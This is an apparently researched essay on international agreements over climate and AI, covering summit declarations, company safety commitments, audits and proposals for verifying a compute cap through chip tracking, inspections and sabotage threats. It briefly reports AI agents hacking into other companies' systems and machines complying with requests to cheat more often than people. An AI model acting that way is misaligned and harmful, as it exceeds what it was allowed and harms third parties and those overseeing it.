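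Only about a dozen of nearly 200 countries met the Paris Agreement's February 2025 deadline for submitting their 2035 targets, though most submitted theirs later. The climate outlook has still improved. In 2015 the United Nations Environment Programme expected existing policies to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century, and by 2025 its estimate was about 2.8°C. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper in those years, partly because governments subsidised them, and nobody can say with confidence how much the agreement contributed to the improvement.

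### A charge at the border

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is meant to keep factories from moving abroad to avoid the EU's carbon price. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity must buy certificates for the emissions from producing these goods, at about the price European companies pay. If the producer has already paid a carbon price at home, the EU deducts it. The charge is narrower than the penalties in Nordhaus' climate club, which would apply to all exports from countries outside the club.

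The EU can do this without any other state's consent because it controls access to its market, and its customs officers can turn away goods from an importer that lacks authorisation. Compliance was poor at first, when little was at stake. From October 2023 importers only had to file reports, and in Sweden about 11% of the companies concerned filed the first one on time, partly because the online system had technical faults. The charge applies to goods imported from 1 January 2026. A week after that date, the Commission reported that more than 12,000 companies had applied for authorisation.

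It is too early to measure any effect on emissions. Importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. The first bills will also be small, because the EU still gives its own factories most of their permits free and reduces the charge on imports to match. The EU will phase out the free permits by 2034.

Other governments have begun to respond to the EU's carbon border charge. Turkey, which sells much of its steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for its own carbon market, so that it can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, but it had planned to widen the market before the EU proposed the charge. Russia complained to the WTO in May 2025. The United States used its own market power, and in an August 2025 trade deal the EU promised to work on more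 flexible treatment for American companies.

Foreign producers may also be able to lower what they pay without cutting emissions. A steelmaker with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean plant's steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The charge gives it a reason to clean up the dirty plant only if Europe buys more than the clean plant can make, or if other large markets adopt similar charges.

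## International AI commitments and how far they have been kept

Governments can measure whether another state has kept to a tariff ceiling or a ban on CFCs, but few international texts on AI allow this. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes a patchwork of principles, codes and declarations, most of them voluntary. Companies have also made promises, some at the same summits where governments signed declarations. A company that breaks such a promise does not put its government in breach, because the government made a different commitment.

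The table covers the main texts that states have agreed.

| Text | Legally binding? | What states promised | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No | To study the risks of advanced AI together and keep meeting | Nobody | Criticism at most |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | No | To work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Nobody | Criticism at most |
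| Paris and New Delhi declarations (2025 and 2026) | No | General principles on open, inclusive and beneficial AI | Nobody | Criticism at most |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, for its parties once in force | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where AI is used | The parties, using their own reports | No penalty |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No sign of it | To hold talks and warn each other of serious incidents | Nobody named | None stated |
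| US-China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | No sign of it | To keep humans involved in military decisions | Nobody named | None stated |

### Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the EU. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again.

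The signatories largely kept their promises. South Korea and France hosted the next summits, and an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced a scientific report on AI safety. But these promises were easy to keep. The declaration did not oblige any government to delay a model, inspect a company or spend a particular sum, so it required about as little change in behaviour as the old whaling quotas did. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced models at about the time of the summit. But Britain was the host and both governments were already planning the institutes, so their creation is weak evidence that the declaration changed anything.

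In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU made a more specific promise, saying they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. These thresholds would mark the levels of danger that are unacceptable without safeguards. The ministers aimed to have proposals ready to discuss before the next summit in France. China attended but did not sign. Agreed thresholds would have made later promises easier to check, because outsiders could have compared a model's test results with a common standard.

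The Paris summit opened in February 2025 without any agreed thresholds, and no government faced consequences. This was not clearly a breach, since the ministers had promised only to work on proposals. But it shows how a state can let a voluntary aim lapse without announcing that it has abandoned it.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. A year later, in New Delhi, all three countries endorsed a declaration that focused on spreading the benefits of AI and made participation in its projects voluntary.

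Csernatoni predicted in October 2024 that Paris would play down safety in favour of economic growth. The later summits fit the game theorists' expectation that a large group will agree to little, but a change in US policy explains at least part of the shift. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, but refused to sign in Paris three weeks after President Trump took office.

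### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign the convention, on 5 September 2024. China did not take part in the negotiations.

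The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council members. A year after the signing ceremony, it still lacked the required ratifications. Until it enters into force, its signatories only have to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

The convention requires its parties to make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to give people a way to complain. It also requires each party to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, though a party can decide against either and still comply.

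Three limits on the convention's scope matter for dangerous AI. The first concerns private companies, which build most of the advanced models. A party must apply the convention's rules to its own public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Two governments could therefore both comply even if one licenses its AI laboratories and the other only issues guidance to them.

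The convention also largely excludes national security. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. National defence is excluded entirely. Csernatoni finds the language on security vague enough to raise doubts about whether it can be enforced.

The convention also generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If a company trained a highly dangerous model and used it only in its own research, its government might have no duty under the convention to intervene.

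Each party must report, within two years of joining and at intervals after that, on what it has done. A conference of the parties discusses how the convention is working, but it cannot fine or expel a party. The parties settle disputes by negotiation. Csernatoni concludes that the convention lacks robust reporting and enforcement and could be read as a set of minimum standards.

It is also too early for a record of compliance, because the first reports would not have been due until 2028 even if the fifth ratification had arrived in October 2025. Many of those reports will be hard to fault, because governments can choose how to deal with private companies.

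### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, held one round of official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but no second round before President Biden left office. Talks resumed in 2026 alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges between the two teams shortly before President Xi visited Washington in September. American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

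After the summit, China and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. The White House did not define "incident". On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

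These gaps make the promise to warn nearly impossible to break. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The published terms do not make clear whether a similar case would now require a warning to Beijing.

Both countries would benefit from a warning about a model that was spreading out of control, so the channel could be largely self-enforcing in that case. But a government that reports an incident also reveals what its companies' models can do and where their security failed. This is a milder form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found with inspections, and it gives each side a reason to stay silent about the incidents the other most wants to know about. Governments may also decline to use a channel that exists. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined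 a call from his American counterpart.

The promised follow-up took place at least in part. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, and Bessent described the result to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of that interview, mentions neither a separate session of the AI dialogue nor a working alert channel. It is therefore unclear whether officials held the dialogue they had scheduled. Whether a meeting took place on schedule is one of the few things in these arrangements that outsiders could check, if the governments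 published what their officials did.

Both governments have also limited how far the talks can go. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### Human control of military AI

Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the trip's main achievements. It has no published joint text, and his descriptions of it differ. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human.

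If an army let a drone choose and attack a single vehicle without asking anyone, it would violate the first version but probably not the other two. Even the strictest version leaves open what it means for a human to be "involved". An officer might approve each target, or approve a plan in the morning that software then carries out all day. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

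A foreign observer would also struggle to detect a breach, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program ordered it. Without agreed wording or a means of checking, nobody can yet judge whether either country is complying.

A narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The statement was not legally binding either, but it concerned one identifiable decision. It was probably easy to make, because neither government had much wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. The wider understanding would require more of both governments if it restricted weapons that both armies want, and a government looking for a way around it could then exploit its vagueness.

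Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Rivals can keep a narrow agreement while they compete elsewhere. The United States and the Soviet Union did so with missiles, but they had a detailed text and a way to count the missiles.

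### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always stay in control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

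The Manchester Compact is only a proposal, with no parties and no obligations. Independent checks would go further than anything in the summit declarations, depending on who carried them out and what they could see. But the G20 works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. Britain may have to choose between a weak text that the United States accepts and a stronger one among fewer countries.

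### Testing the companies' promises of 2023 and 2024

Researchers have more evidence about companies than about states, because some company promises are specific enough to score. In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine others joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights (the parameters a model learns in training), help people recognise AI-generated content and publish their models' limitations. The commitments did not provide for an inspector or penalties.

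In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

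These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero, and it might have good reason to stay silent, since details of its defences could help a thief. The public cannot tell whether a low score reflects poor security or secrecy. The commitments were also vague, so Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count as keeping them. The companies also do different work, so a promise to secure unreleased frontier models means less for a firm that mostly builds products on other firms' models.

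The scores also do not measure what the commitments achieved. OpenAI and its main rivals already tested their models before July 2023, and the study did not compare signatories with similar companies that had promised nothing. Because of this same selection problem, a company could have scored 83% either by changing its behaviour or by promising to continue what it already did.

At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. On paper this last promise is demanding, because it could require a company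 to give up a valuable product.

It is easy to check whether a company published a document by a known date, and many did not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft on time and said it would finish the document within three months, but took about six.

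The frameworks' content was weaker still by one demanding standard. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 documents would have scored only 52%. The largest gaps included the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of clear thresholds for pausing development.

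The low scores do not prove that the companies broke the Seoul commitments, which did not require them to meet aviation or nuclear power standards. But the missing pause thresholds make the strongest Seoul promise hard to check, because if a company has never stated what level of danger would make it stop, outsiders cannot show that it passed that level. The study also graded only documents, so it does not show whether engineers followed them.

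An accusation against Google shows how hard it is to establish a breach. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its main safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides had an argument, because the signatories had promised transparency about how they tested their models but had not agreed to publish the information on the day of release. No body had the authority to settle the dispute, and the only consequence for Google was bad publicity.

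Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. This is the same kind of reciprocity as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it might deter a rival that feared the result. But the first company to abandon its promise can also give the others a reason to follow, and each company judges for itself when that has happened.

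### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI. The Accord is a domestic arrangement and gives other governments no rights. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

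Trump called the AI accord he released with tech executives "morally binding". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have technical controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team should make sure these controls work, and an outside auditor should assess them independently. Both should report to an independent committee of the company's board.

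The Accord initially set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments, some of which outsiders could check more easily than others.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could outsiders check it? |
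|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Only if the company gives details |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors check whether the company is keeping the Accord | Partly, but a company that misses the date can still say that it tried |

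Both deadlines were still in the future when the companies agreed to them, so nobody can yet say whether they have complied. The early deadlines also cover preparation more than safety. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company can hire an auditor on time and then keep it waiting for months.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that the companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight extends (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). The auditor's task illustrates his point, because the auditor must assess whether a company's controls operate as intended, and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore pass a firm whose modest controls work perfectly and fail one that attempted something more ambitious and fell short. The companies will also choose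 their auditors before their minimum standards are due.

An audit of this kind could still be useful. It might show the company's directors that a monitoring system misses most of what its designers expected it to catch. The public would benefit more if the auditors published their findings, because employees, investors and journalists could then compare them with the company's claims. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue American companies for deceiving consumers, so a false public claim about an audit might carry a legal risk that the Accord does not create.

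The administration could apply some pressure, but it has mixed motives. The task force had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, but it was also meant to prevent 'overregulation', according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The government would therefore have to criticise some of the president's important allies if they missed a deadline, though this does not show that donations shaped the Accord.

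Voters might push harder, since 73% of Americans in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Xinyuan Dai's theory predicts that such voters can enforce a promise if they learn that someone has broken it. The Accord gives them little information about broken promises, because the companies have promised to report to their own boards but not to the public.

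## Design studies: could breaches of an AI agreement be detected and punished?

None of the AI commitments made so far gives a government the right to inspect another country's data centres. Several research groups have worked out what a stricter agreement would need. They often start with a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed principles for such a cap from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

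Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, but a FLOP count is fairly easy to define. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would therefore forbid repeating the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Other drafts set the ceiling at 10^25 or 10^27.

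The lower the ceiling, the smaller the violations inspectors must be able to find. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of these chips would need about 28 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^27. A low ceiling leaves a wider safety margin, but a cheat can break it faster and with fewer chips.

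Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, historically by a factor of about three per year. After five years at that rate, a developer could use 4 × 10^21 FLOP to achieve what once took 10^24, which would be too little to require reporting under the draft. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. That ban would be harder to check than the ceiling, because such research may need only a few people and ordinary computers.

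### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI hardware and found that inspectors would have to track new chips, locate existing ones and monitor the use of both. New chips would be easier to deal with than existing ones because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and governments could halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

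Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

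Satellites can usually reveal a data centre with 10,000 H100s or more, but smaller ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government had deliberately hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site near the limit of satellite detection could exceed the draft's ceiling in about a day.

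In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), an earlier review from the same institute as the draft agreement, Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips through the supply chain rather than rely on searching for secret data centres. The draft gives members 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into declared sites and register it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

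Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use a method called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a record of every job its chips perform. Inspectors rerun some of these jobs on computers that both sides trust and compare the results with the record. They then add up the chip time they could not confirm. The data centre passes if this total is too small for a forbidden training run.

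A low ceiling makes this test very strict. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them. If a cheater could spread the run over a year, they would have to account for about 99.7%. The same site could not exceed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP within a year even if it used every chip.

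Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts to see what else inspectors could use. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describes six "layers" of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. The table groups these layers with chip records and inspections.

| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | Is it ready? | Main weakness |
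|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who owns chips and where new ones go | Partly | Gaps for chips already sold |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips are still there | Yes | The host must grant access |
| Security features built into chips | What the chips have been running | Basic versions exist | Not yet secure against a determined state |
| Devices outside the chips, such as network taps and power meters | Whether activity matches the operator's record | No | Engineers have yet to build or test many of them |
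| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Yes | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Secret projects and false records | Yes | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

The two reviews broadly agree on timing. Baker and colleagues think the methods based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably evade the hardware methods until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they studied need years of work, although engineers might need less than two years to design and test one kind of secure processor that could be added to existing chips. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology, as when inspectors inside a data centre depend less on a tamper-proof chip.

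Governments may refuse that access because inspectors can learn more than they need to, as in arms control. The draft agreement allows less physical access and more automated checks at sites that matter for national security, but the automated checks are not ready.

Baker and colleagues expect the six layers to be largely independent, so that each would reinforce the others. If six fully independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, together they would catch about 98% of cheats. But several layers could fail for the same reason. A device attached to a declared chip cannot detect an undeclared one, and a small secret project has fewer potential whistleblowers and leaves less for intelligence agencies to find. The review concerns the use of thousands of chips for several months, so its optimistic findings apply better to a high ceiling than to a ceiling of 10^24.

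### From suspicion to verdict

Suppose one government suspects another of training a forbidden model at an undeclared site. Under the draft agreement, it sends a notice, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask the agreement's Executive Council for a surprise inspection. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. The inspectors must be acceptable to both sides, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

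The council would decide by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. The draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, much as the Soviet Union could under the Biological Weapons Convention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar limit in proposals for an "IAEA for AI", because the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot enforce anything alone.

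The accuser could still learn something from a refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat lack of cooperation as a violation in itself. Such a rule would help a government that already wanted to respond, but it would not oblige anyone else to join in.

Even without a veto, the procedure could take six days, while 10,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in 28 hours. A single run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would probably not produce anything catastrophic, and Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling partly to leave room for error. But a state that had decided to abandon the agreement would carry out more runs.

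### Who would act against a great power

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that its methods only detect violations, so someone must then investigate and act. The draft agreement starts with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Sanctions against either would have to come from governments willing to lose trade with one of the world's two largest economies. The threat of sanctions would be much more believable if the two powers acted together against a smaller country.

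A few countries could also cut off the violator's supply of chips. Under the draft, members must refuse to supply AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members in nearly all cases, and the council could recommend sanctions against a member. If China cheated, the United States and its partners could tighten their existing export controls, although China is developing its own supply chain. If the United States cheated, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to punish a country they depend on for their security. Cutting off supply also works slowly, because the violator keeps its existing chips, which last for several years.

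Shared control of the hardware would act faster. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a version in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any member can stop it by withholding a key, without help from an army or customs service. But a member could shut down a rival's data centres over a false alarm, or threaten to do so in an unrelated quarrel. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action, which prevents abuse but may give the violator or its allies a veto. The draft has the same problem, since it would leave the decision to disable chips to the council. Finke assumes that shared keys will not be available. Even if they were, they could not stop chips that inspectors had never found.

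Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers may soon deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, which they could do without anyone's approval. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They say they are describing how rivals may behave and are not calling for attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out how sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

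The draft agreement would write this threat into law. If a member has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, it may use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb facilities as a last resort. It must explain its actions publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger is over. The other members promise not to treat the attack as a provocation, but a nuclear-armed state whose data centres had just been bombed would have little reason to keep that promise. The draft also classifies such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one.

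Sabotage is the only one of these responses that a great power could clearly carry out alone against another. It is also the most dangerous if the evidence is wrong, as it was in Iraq. It has to come early, because a state that has finished training a model can copy it to other sites, and bombing the original data centre would not destroy those copies.

### Enforcement by the AI itself

Two proposals avoid the need for a state willing to punish violators. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim proposes a broad public pledge that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. The future superintelligence would enforce the pledge. If it shared human ideas of fairness and knew about the pledge, it might withhold rewards from the people who had cheated to build it, or even punish them.

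The pledge would be easy to make, and a government considering a breach could not be sure that its AI system would ignore the pledge. But a government that expected to control the system could also expect to train it to be loyal. Manheim replies that building such a system would be foolish, because even its makers could not trust an AI that ignored widely accepted commitments. That may be true, but a government that understood this would already have a strong reason not to cheat. Manheim expects the pledge to change incentives only modestly and does not claim that it would be enough.

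*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a measure that could start earlier, in which states would design their AI agents to follow instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. An agent would refuse to help set up an illegal training run, as an honest engineer might. The paper cites studies in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did, so ordinary AI agents could make treaties easier to break. If treaty-following agents worked, states might need fewer intrusive inspections.

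Here the violator's own AI agents would enforce the treaty, so other states would have to know that it was not also running agents elsewhere that would break the treaty on its orders. This raises the same problem of hidden chips and unverified workloads. The designers would also have to make the agents interpret treaties correctly and resist tampering, and according to the proposal, technical, legal and political obstacles remain. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make today's systems follow agreed principles after a few years of research, but that doing the same with much more capable systems may be extremely difficult.

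### Leaving with four months' notice

A state can avoid the penalties for a breach by withdrawing lawfully. The draft agreement has no end date, but a member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary circumstances require it. Finke studied the exit terms of eight earlier arrangements on weapons and the environment. These terms mostly regulated how a state could leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose, and none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had.

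| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | Two years |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months |
| START, on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years | Six months |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date, but no withdrawal in the first three years | One year |
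| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months |

Finke recommends a five-year term for an AI agreement between NATO's members and China. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling safely. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

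The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the ceiling and starts building a data centre for them. The members need enough time to leave and stay ahead. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider catch up while the members were still bound. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods shorter than four months. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI.

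A four-month notice period chosen on this reasoning protects members from outsiders more than from each other. A great power that wanted to leave would already have data centres, so it could prepare lawfully for four months and start training as soon as the notice expired. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States, so four months' warning of a US withdrawal would not be enough for China to catch up. A longer notice period would help the remaining members in that case but hurt them if the threat came from outside the agreement.

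Finke expects reputation to be the main reason a great power would keep such an agreement. That depends on the violator still needing the other states afterwards. If advanced AI made a country rich and powerful enough to do without trading partners, a bad reputation would do it little harm.

### Can verification replace trust?

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries can make a pact without agreeing about surveillance, censorship or military AI, because neither would benefit from losing control of a system that could copy itself or help to make biological weapons. Wagman, who once led a risk group at the international body against money laundering, suggests that they agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. Both would slow specified work when these signs appeared. Perfect verification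 is impossible, but Wagman thinks a pact can work if cheating is detectable and has serious enough consequences.

The argument is strongest if both governments believe that a race would end badly even for the winner. Each then prefers restraint as long as the other does the same. In the terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reward for cheating, T, would be lower than the reward for cooperating, R. Neither side would have to punish the other. Inspectors would only have to reassure each government that the other was complying, and if they found a breach, the other side could resume its own development without asking anyone.

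The argument fails if a government expects to control the system it builds and to gain a lasting advantage. Detecting the project then helps only if other governments still have time to stop it, as North Korea showed.

The case for verification therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI, which inspectors cannot check and which may change. A government could sign because it feared losing control of AI, then decide a few years later that its own engineers had solved the problem. Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

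Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause AI development but can advance in secret. Cooperation can last while the monitoring needed to deter a secret project costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But if computing power keeps growing during the pause, a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In the model, verified safety research on both sides lets cooperation last longer, until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but the results suggest that an agreement would need to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

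The designers have worked much more on detecting breaches than on responding to them. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their review, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what response would deter a violation. Responding would be easier if a breach took longer to carry out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Even slow sanctions could then take effect in time. Their draft instead keeps the chips running under supervision so that people can go on using today's AI, but other states would then have to react much faster.

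## Strong national enforcement compared with a weak global accord on AI

Many governments already have the kinds of inspections and penalties that the drafters of an AI treaty have to design. National enforcement means that a state uses its own law against actors on its territory and against foreign actors that want its market or goods. This includes enforcement by the EU, because its regulators can inspect and fine a company without its home government's consent. Most laws on advanced AI are very new, so there is more evidence about what powers the authorities have than about how they have used them.

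### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

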